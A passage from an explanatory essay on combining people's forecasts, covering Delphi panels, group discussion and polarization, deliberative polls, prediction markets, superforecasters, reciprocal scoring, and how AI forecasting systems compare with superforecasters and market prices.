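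The paper describes both kinds of group as better than chance (50%) on most measures. But 19 of the 29 claims replicated, so always predicting success would have been 66% accurate. After discussion, neither kind of group did better than that. Their accuracy was almost the same by then, though the experienced groups had become slightly less accurate. With only 29 claims, these changes could easily be due to chance.

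### Giving more weight to people with more reasons

If people who give good reasons also tend to forecast well, an organizer could give more weight to those who offer more good reasons. Wintle and colleagues had analysts sort participants' written comments into categories, such as the size of the effect or the reputation of the field, and count how many categories each person used. People who used a wider range of reasons made more accurate forecasts.

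*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the same data to test 21 ways of combining forecasts. Two gave more weight to people who gave a greater number of distinct reasons, and both had poor Brier scores compared with the other methods. But the differences were small, and 25 claims are too few to rank 21 methods reliably.

Hanea and colleagues suggest that participants may not have written down all the reasons they mentioned in conversation. Wintle and colleagues found that the median written answer to the main question about replication was only 22 words long. The number of reasons may also have stopped mattering once people had talked. By the second estimate, everyone in a group had heard the same reasons, so the person who had written down the most no longer knew more than the others.

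### Choices for a panel organizer

An organizer should record everyone's forecast before any exchange and publish it alongside their final one. The spread of the first forecasts shows how much people disagreed, while the spread of the final ones also depends on how much pressure they felt to move toward the median.

Whether to show panelists the median depends on the panel's purpose. Dalkey's students improved after seeing it, so showing it can be worthwhile when the only goal is a better estimate. If readers will treat the panel's agreement as evidence, it is safer to circulate facts and arguments without the numbers. Facts should come with their sources, so that panelists can see when two people are relying on the same source. On a contested question, the organizer could ask people on each side to choose some of the facts.

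The organizer also has to decide which reasons to pass on, and can easily choose badly. In the forecasting tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, the rationales that readers rated as tips averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample, but the forecasts behind them were about as accurate as those in the main sample. Merging reasons that make the same point would save reading time and stop one argument from looking like several.

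Asking for probabilities is better than asking for a yes or no, because people can then respond to a modest argument with a modest change. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, participants changed 60% of their estimates, typically by around 12 percentage points. Many of these changes would not have shown up in a yes-or-no vote.

There is little evidence on how many people a panel needs. Published recommendations range from 5 to 60, and the 2023 experiment found no effect of panel size on accuracy. As with any tally, recruiting from more clusters will usually help more than recruiting more people.

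Organizers should fix the number of rounds in advance, because stopping when people agree rewards convergence, and "agreement" is easy to define after the fact. The Science.gov page *Sample records for delphi consensus study* includes the abstract of a 2014 review of Delphi studies. Researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 of the studies, but they had set a threshold for consensus beforehand in only 42 of those.

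The same goes for the formula that combines the forecasts. R Consortium's *Introducing {aggreCAT}* describes free software with 29 such formulas, so an organizer could pick one that gives the answer they wanted.

Finally, the organizer can ask everyone who changes their forecast which fact or argument changed their mind. Some who were following the majority will give a respectable reason instead. But if most can't name anything they didn't already know, the panel's new agreement adds very little evidence beyond its first forecasts.

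## Letting people talk: discussion groups and deliberative polls

People in a conversation can ask what a reason means, object to it and hear the reply at once, which is hard in a Delphi panel. Conversation helps groups most when one member can show the others why an answer is right. Forecasters can rarely do this, and the evidence that talking improves forecasts is weaker.

### When one person can prove the answer

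In the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle from the psychology of reasoning, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many people pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

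In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave this task to 143 students. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 15 of the 20 groups of five or six did (75%). If groups had succeeded only when a member could solve the puzzle alone, about 40% would have solved it, so some groups probably worked it out together. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

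In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups do well because the person with the right answer is also the most confident and the others give in. They gave 42 students trick questions such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (It costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.) Each student then read another participant's argument, printed on paper with nothing to show how confident its author was. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

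In a second experiment, 166 people gave the same wrong answer to a logic puzzle and then read an argument for the right one. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%).

The researchers then had 22 groups of students discuss the same puzzle. In 11 groups, at least one member had already solved it alone, and all 11 adopted that answer, including four in which someone else was more confident. Three more groups found the answer although no member had started with it. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. The researchers excluded one group that contained a solver but settled on a different answer, on the grounds that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

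Arguments did not always outweigh confidence. In an experiment with 10-year-olds, only 8 of the 13 groups with a solver correctly answered a problem based on a puzzle about a trader who buys and sells the same horse twice. When the solvers were less confident on average than the rest of their group, one group in four got it right. Trouche and colleagues also cite earlier work on base-rate problems, in which arguments for the right answer were no more convincing than arguments for the wrong one. The Bayesian problem that so many readers got wrong in the study by Marcoci and colleagues is of this type.

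Their explanation is that experts took a long time to agree on the answers to such problems, so beginners can hardly be expected to recognize the better argument. Contested forecasts present the same difficulty. If informed people have heard each other's arguments for years and still disagree, an hour of discussion among non-experts is unlikely to reveal who is right.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

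Discussion can improve estimates made from memory, even when nobody can prove them. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018), 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone first, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

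One likely reason is that groups ignore absurd answers. Suppose five people guess that the tower is 250, 280, 320, 350 and 1,000 meters tall. Their average is 440. If the group persuades the last person to drop the guess of 1,000, the average of the rest is 300, much closer to the true height of 330. But the median of the original five guesses is 320, which is closer still and requires no discussion. A fair test of discussion should therefore compare its result with the median of the original guesses as well as their average.

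The small groups also can't influence each other, so an error that spreads through one stays there. A large meeting lacks this protection, as does a website where everyone reads the same thread.

In *Democratic Forecast*, Dezecache and colleagues (2022) similarly reported that small groups that deliberated predicted future events better than individuals or crowds did.

### Teams in forecasting tournaments

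The longest test of team forecasting comes from the geopolitical tournament whose rationales Karvetski and colleagues studied. University of Pennsylvania researchers assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to about 20 teams averaging 15 people each. According to Medical Xpress (2015), participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, and the teams did about 10% better than the individuals.

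Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data and disputed this. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could score well by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. Once the models separated these strategies from ability, the apparent effect of teamwork and training on ability shrank or largely disappeared, and in some cases turned negative. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of what makes a forecaster accurate. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers every question within the same period.

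For someone interpreting a tally on a single question, Hauenstein and colleagues' concern seems more relevant than Mellers's reply. If everyone in a group answers the same question on the same day, skill at choosing questions doesn't help. The 10% may therefore overstate how much discussion would help such a group. However, a statistical model of "ability" depends on its assumptions, and the proposed experiment would be better evidence.

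The Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics experiment, which supplied the ratings of rationales used in an earlier section, could help settle the matter. Its main purpose is to measure how team deliberation affects accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues describe data from 3,143 people on 24 questions. The researchers collected individual forecasts before any team interaction, so they can measure how much each person's forecast improved. The questions resolved in summer 2025, but as of June 2026 the institute had published only its plan for the study, so we don't yet know whether discussion helped in this experiment.

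Teammates also tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compared 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy, two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. For three people, the figure was 1.21. People randomly assigned the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Team membership may not have been random, so similar people might have ended up together. Still, it is safer to count agreement within a team as fewer independent opinions than the same agreement among strangers.

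Choosing a varied team may help only if the team is large. In *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan varied how similar the members of online groups were to one another. Diversity improved forecasts in groups of about 25 people but worsened them in groups of about five.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, even though one of the best reasons to meet is that different people know different things.

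Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. When every student read all the information, about two-thirds of them preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each student saw all of A's bad points but only a few of the good ones. The members of each group still had all the facts between them and could have discovered that A was best by comparing notes, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose A.

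This can happen even if nobody holds anything back. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact known to everyone has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one member. In a group of ten, the chance rises to 97% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one member knows. The students also started out preferring the wrong candidate, so they had little reason to look for facts in A's favor.

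*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) reviewed 65 studies of this kind. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members each had all of it.

These experiments show that people can discuss a question, agree and be wrong even when they jointly hold enough information to be right. They don't show how often real groups fail this way, because researchers designed them to hide the best answer. Agreement after a meeting is more convincing if the organizer first asked everyone to write down anything they knew that others might not, and made sure the group discussed it.

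### Discussions between AI models

When the members of a group are AI models, researchers can control exactly what information each one has, and can even use copies of the same model. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm had groups of three models forecast 202 resolved questions from Metaculus. Each model then read the others' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others consisted of three copies of one of these models. The researchers also varied whether all three models received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

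They scored each group's median forecast by its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
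| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is about 4%, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It is the only statistically significant change of the four, and it would not pass the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that is usual for four tests. The evidence for a difference between groups of different models and groups of copies is somewhat stronger. When all members had the same information, the groups of different models improved by 0.020 and the groups of copies got worse by 0.020, a gap of about two and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

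The experiment provides little evidence about whether pooling information helps, because the background information didn't make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate. If that information was useless to the models, sharing it couldn't have made their forecasts more accurate.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a similar pattern using real conversations. (Navajas also led the study of the live crowd.) Three small models from different companies tried to agree on an answer, chatting for up to ten rounds in messages averaging seven words. Before talking, a group's average estimate of the number of disks in a jar was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 2.5 for its agreed answer. Letting the models see each other's estimates without talking helped less.

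They also had the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of 12 independent forecasts on 31 of the 44, and about as accurate as betting prices on Polymarket. This is impressive given that the models had no news from the previous year, but 44 results is a small sample and the favorite won 35 of them.

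Copies of the same model again gained nothing from talking, though the researchers tested this only on the jars and on reviews of research papers. In the World Cup test, Google's model by itself was more accurate than the groups, but it would have been hard to pick in advance because it had been the worst of the three at judging papers.

Copies of a model may do better if they have different information to share. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* describes a system in which three copies each read some documents that the others hadn't seen. On 250 questions from Polymarket, their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.165. When all three read the same documents and also saw each other's probabilities, one round of discussion removed about three-quarters of their disagreement, and the score was 0.182. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would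 have scored slightly better, at 0.178.

The paper credits the division of documents for most of this improvement. But copies that all read the same documents also scored 0.165 when they exchanged reasons without probabilities, so hiding the probabilities worked just as well on these questions. Dividing the documents did help on a second set of 231 questions (0.221 against 0.243). Skipping the discussion raised the score on the first set only to 0.170, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging forecasts based on different evidence, with discussion adding a little.

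### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

A group whose members lean the same way usually leans further that way after talking. Psychologists call this group polarization. One explanation is that people want to be at least as committed as their peers. Another, from Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments, most of which favor the side the group already prefers.

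Suppose a conclusion starts at even odds, each argument for it doubles the odds, and each argument against it halves them. Everyone in a group knows three arguments for the conclusion and one against, though not all the same ones, so each person puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. Together they know seven arguments for and three against, so after sharing them, they all reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

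If those ten arguments are the only ones, 94% is correct and the group was right to become more extreme. The two analysts in the previous section, who each said 90% based on different facts, should also have ended up above 90%. But suppose there are four more arguments against the conclusion, known only to people outside the group. The correct answer is then 50%, and the discussion has moved everyone further from it. Nobody in the group has reasoned badly, and they can't tell from their discussion that arguments are missing.

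Burnstein and Vinokur (1975), in *What a Person Thinks upon Learning He Has Chosen Differently from Others*, tested whether people shift just because they learn what others chose. Some participants saw other people's choices and then wrote arguments for them. Others saw the choices but had to write about a different problem. Only the first group shifted, so knowing the choices wasn't enough without time to think of reasons for them. Isenberg (1986), in *Group Polarization*, reviewed the experiments on both explanations and found support for each, with an average correlation of .75 for persuasive arguments and .44 for comparison with peers.

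For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within groups also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

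Each city's second vote would have looked more decisive than its first. But the cities moved in opposite directions, so on any question with a right answer, at least one would have moved away from it. Similarly, on a forum whose members mostly share a view about AI risk, a vote on arguments after a long discussion may be more lopsided than one before it because the members have exchanged a one-sided set of arguments.

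### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll tries to give people the benefits of discussion without this problem. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. It usually works like this:

1. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to an event, often lasting a weekend.
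2. Participants receive a briefing that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the issue in randomly assigned groups of a dozen or so, each with a trained moderator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
4. Each group chooses questions to ask a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with each other.
5. Participants privately answer the original survey again. The organizers don't ask them to reach a consensus.

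*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell 2002) analyzes the first national deliberative poll, which was held in Britain in 1994 and was about crime. Of the 869 people interviewed, 301 attended the discussions. They did better on factual questions afterward, and many changed their minds. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

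Fishkin replies that the Colorado experiment lacked the features that prevent polarization. Its groups were like-minded by design and had no balanced briefing or opposing experts, so they were almost certain to hear one-sided arguments. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn checked this against data from 21 deliberative polls. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme. If anything, opinions became slightly more moderate.

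At America in One Room, a 2019 event with more than 500 registered US voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that divided them most. A control group answered the same surveys without attending, so news coverage is unlikely to explain the change. Whether discussion polarizes people therefore seems to depend on who is in the room and what they hear.

But a deliberative poll can avoid polarization and still lead people to a false conclusion. Everyone reads the same briefing and hears the same experts, so participants can all pick up the same errors, like those in the engineers' planning document. Balance doesn't solve this, because giving two sides equal space will mislead people if the evidence strongly favors one of them. On a contested forecast, the organizers also have to decide which sides to include, which is often part of the dispute.

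Polls on AI have mostly been about what companies and governments should do. In 2023, for example, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including where they should get their information and how human they should seem. Later events can't show whether answers to such questions are right.

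Deliberative polls measure participants' considered opinions and factual knowledge, but seldom the accuracy of their forecasts. If 60% of participants accept an argument for AI risk after a weekend of study, that is better evidence of how persuasive informed members of the public find it than an ordinary survey would provide. How much the result should change a forecast depends on whether participants' forecasts become more accurate, which the polls seldom test. Organizers could test this by asking participants for the probabilities of a few events in the coming year, both before and after the discussion, and comparing the Brier scores.

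## Replacing votes with bets, track records or predictions of others

People who answer a poll or speak in a discussion group usually lose nothing by being wrong. Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, and forecasting tournaments keep a record of each participant's errors. Both methods give some people more influence than others, which is an improvement if the people with more influence know more.

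### How bets become a price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a factory opens on time, and it last sold for $60. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that such a price implies a probability of 60%, because a 60% chance of $100 is worth $60 on average.

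Now a trader who has visited the site decides that the chance is 75%. Sellers are offering ten contracts at $60, ten at $64, ten at $70 and ten at $78. The trader buys the first thirty for $1,940 but not the last ten, which cost more than the $75 the trader thinks each is worth. If the factory opens on time, the contracts pay $3,000, for a profit of $1,060. If it opens late, the trader loses the whole $1,940. At a probability of 75%, the expected profit is 0.75 × $3,000 − $1,940 = $310.

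The latest price is $70, so one person has moved the forecast by ten points. In a vote among 100 people, the same person could have moved the result by only one point. This greater influence helps correct errors that most people share. If everyone else has relied on an optimistic planning document, a poll will repeat its mistake, but a trader who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

Stakes can also move the price far from the majority view. Suppose 90 people think an event is 40% likely and can risk $10 each, while ten people think it is 80% likely and can risk $1,000 each. The 90 run out of money first, and the price settles at 80%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the people with more money know more. Over many questions, accurate traders gain money and inaccurate ones lose it, so influence should shift toward the more accurate traders. But this takes many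 resolved bets, which a new market on a distant event doesn't have.

Trading in real markets can be very unequal. In the market Dana and colleagues studied, the ten most active of 535 traders placed about a third of the orders, and the top 50 placed 60%.

### Markets compared with scored polls

The Good Judgment Project, the University of Pennsylvania group in the geopolitical tournament described earlier, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities in polls. Poll forecasters received Brier scores, and some worked in teams. Atanasov and colleagues report the results for 261 events in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and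 adjusted the result for miscalibration. The polls had the largest advantage in the early stages of questions that stayed open for a long time.

Traders and poll respondents in such comparisons see different information. Dana and colleagues avoided this problem by making traders state a probability before each order, so the same people supplied both kinds of forecast. The table shows the results for 113 questions, with the published scores halved to match the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

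| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Average of the most recent fifth only | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, moved closer to 0% or 100% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the adjusted probabilities | 0.105 |

The adjusted probabilities were not significantly better than the price (p = 0.15), and the gap was small, like assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. The average of the adjusted probabilities and the price did significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004), so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that their trades had not put into the price.

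These results suggest that markets beat simple polls largely because they combine opinions better, and that a poll can match them without any betting if it also combines opinions well. Forecasters' weights in the poll ran from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, and the researchers then raised them to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. However, the traders competed for status, not money, and a market with large cash prizes might attract better-informed people.

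### Markets on whether studies replicate

Researchers have also run markets on whether published findings will hold up in new studies, as the repliCATS panels tried to predict. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them (62%) replicated. Other researchers had predicted the results, first in a survey and then by trading in a market. The average market price implied that 63% would replicate, and the average survey answer was 61%. Market prices had a rank correlation of .84 with the outcomes, compared with .76 for the survey, but 21 studies are too few to show that the market was better.

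In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four such projects. Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, while always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at .58, and average survey answers at .56. Scientists clearly knew something about which findings would replicate, but markets were hardly better than surveys at revealing it.

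### Choosing forecasters by their record

The Good Judgment Project also tested three ways of making individual forecasters more accurate: training them in probability for 45 minutes, having them work in teams, and moving the best performers into teams of their own (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people who became the first superforecasters, into five teams of 12. The next table gives second-year results for questions open for at least a month, again with the scores halved.

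| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals with training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams without training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Teams with training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered individuals' scores by about 8%, which is a good result for 45 minutes of training. Superforecasters' scores were about 39% lower than the trained teams' scores. Superforecasters were already as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last. These are raw averages, so the dispute in the previous section over forecasters who choose easy questions applies to them too.

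The top 2% didn't fall back toward the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had simply been lucky in the first. This is good evidence of skill. But it doesn't show how much of their advantage came from selection, because all 60 also got skilled teammates at the same time, and the experiment had no comparison group of top performers who carried on as before. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) compared people just above and just below a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, and concluded that teamwork itself improved accuracy. Past accuracy also predicted later accuracy in the data that Karvetski and colleagues analyzed.

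Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeats a more famous claim, that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. Much of the data is classified, so outsiders can't check the claim.

It is much less clear how far this skill carries over to AI risk. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. The best evidence on somewhat longer questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Over periods of up to three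 years, a top forecasting record was therefore about as useful as professional knowledge of the subject, but nobody has a record on questions that take 30 years to resolve.

### Why markets are weaker on distant catastrophes

Dana and colleagues compared the accuracy of market prices and stated beliefs as questions approached resolution. Prices were more accurate in the final days if the market was active. By their estimates, prices and beliefs are equally accurate about three months before resolution, and beliefs are more accurate earlier than that.

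Thin trading makes this worse. If the highest offer to buy is $40 and the lowest offer to sell is $60, someone who thinks the event is 50% likely has no reason to accept either, and the last price may be weeks old. Even a $10 gap between the two offers reduces the estimated break-even point from three months to about seven weeks.

Markets that use cash also discourage long-term bets, because they lock up the bettors' money. Suppose a contract pays $100 in 20 years if an event happens, and the market pays no interest on deposits. If savings elsewhere earn 5% a year, $100 in 20 years is worth only about $38 today. Someone certain that the event will happen should therefore pay no more than $38 for the contract, and someone certain that it won't should put up no more than $38 to bet against it. Their stakes have to add up to $100, but together they are willing to put up only $76, so they don't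 trade. At this interest rate, no two people who care only about expected profit would bet on anything more than about 14 years away, however strongly they disagreed.

Paying interest on deposits would solve that problem, but another arises even on shorter questions. Page and Clemen (2013), whose work Dana and colleagues cite, found that traders are reluctant to tie up a lot of money in a likely outcome for a small return. They prefer cheap bets on long shots, which makes unlikely events look more probable than they are. Dana and colleagues looked for a similar explanation in their own data and didn't find one, but their traders had no cash at stake.

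Traders also need to agree on what counts as the event. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that people in prediction markets constantly game the resolution criteria, and points out that a market can pay out only on something observable. A factory opening is observable, but a contract on whether humanity has "permanently lost power" to AI would be much harder to write, and traders might argue about it for years.

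Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out. The contract could trade at $1 whether traders put the probability of extinction at 1% or 50%.

The bet can also be arranged so that the person who fears extinction gets the money first. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 now and gets back $200 in ten years if humanity survives. Saved at 5%, the $100 would grow to $163, so the sceptic does better on average than by saving only if the chance of repayment is above 163/200, or about 81%. But repayment also depends on the borrower being solvent and willing to pay. The sceptic's opinion about extinction can therefore be inferred only roughly from the terms of the bet, too roughly to detect small probabilities.

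A trader could also buy the original contract and sell it at a profit if other people became more worried. That trader is betting on what other people will believe, and researchers can score that bet without waiting for the event.

### Predicting another group's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, turned this idea into a method for questions that nobody can resolve in time. It works roughly as follows:

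1. The organizer recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart.
2. Members of each group forecast the same question, knowing that their score will depend on how close they come to the *other* group's median.
3. Once both groups have finished, the organizer pays people according to that distance.

If the other group is skilled and trying hard, a forecaster's best prediction of its median will often be their own best estimate of the truth. The method therefore gives forecasters a reason to research and think carefully about a question, even one that won't resolve until 2100.

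The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. People paid to predict a skilled group's median forecast were about as accurate as people paid to predict the outcome. In a second study, two separate groups of skilled forecasters gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The first result is more important because it concerns accuracy. The second shows that the method gives repeatable answers, but two groups that had read the same epidemiology would agree whether or not it was right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

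The main objection is that the method rewards people for matching a mistake they expect others to make. In the earlier example, a planning document led engineers to a median estimate of 30 months when the true answer was 40. Suppose an engineer in a second group discovers the error but expects the first group to have missed it. If the payment depends on squared distance from the first group's median, answering 40 earns this engineer 100 penalty points and answering 30 earns none. In a prediction market that resolves, the engineer could have made money from the same discovery.

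The experiment on resolved questions doesn't answer this objection, because it can only show that shared mistakes were not a big problem on those questions. On AI risk, a forecaster who privately believes 20% but expects the other group to say 2% scores best by saying 2%. The results would then look like a consensus of independent experts, when some were only reporting what they thought the consensus was. An organizer can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for their own probability as well as their prediction of the other group's answer. Their own probability is unpaid, but a large gap between the two would show that people are scoring well by hiding what they believe.

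### AI forecasters against prices and superforecasters

AI systems can now answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, so they can build a track record much faster than people. The Forecasting Research Institute scores these systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as stock prices.

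In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters made them largely alone and updated them little, although their usual method relies on discussion and revision. The AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

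Good Judgment also objects that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters added to the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price given in the question. But even against the older price, 75% of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than repeating that price would have.

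On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

Those two were the only entries to beat the market convincingly before the correction, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for doing well on largely the same questions.

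Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the top ten AI systems as a team scored −20.03 against ten professionals, which on yes-or-no questions corresponds to giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest season, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935).

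Good Judgment replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's professional forecasters are not superforecasters, whose method depends on teams. Still, in about a year, AI systems went from clearly worse than a strong human team to level with it on questions new to both. Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought it was close. However, de Neufville also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

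The Metaculus results also show how much selection matters. When Wilson combined all 274 AI systems instead of the best ten, the team's forecasting score fell from −0.26 to −12.08.

For someone who wants a second opinion on a tally, an AI forecast that stays close to a market price adds little to that price. Contested claims about AI catastrophe have no reliable market price to start from. They are also often conditional, such as claims about what would happen if companies deployed a certain kind of system. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that the experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on those questions. All the scores above come from questions that resolved within about two years, so they don't show whether AI systems, or the people they now match,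 can forecast events decades away.

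## Adjusting a tally for shared information and group loyalty

Markets and track records only help on questions whose outcomes eventually become known. Someone with only a poll can still try to correct its result for two likely problems. People may have relied on the same information, or they may have answered out of loyalty to their group. The organizer can compute each correction below without knowing the outcome, but each depends on an assumption about why people agree.

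### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people expected it to get. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will give each answer.
3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose the answer whose actual share of the vote is higher than its average predicted share.

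Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to expect that most others don't.

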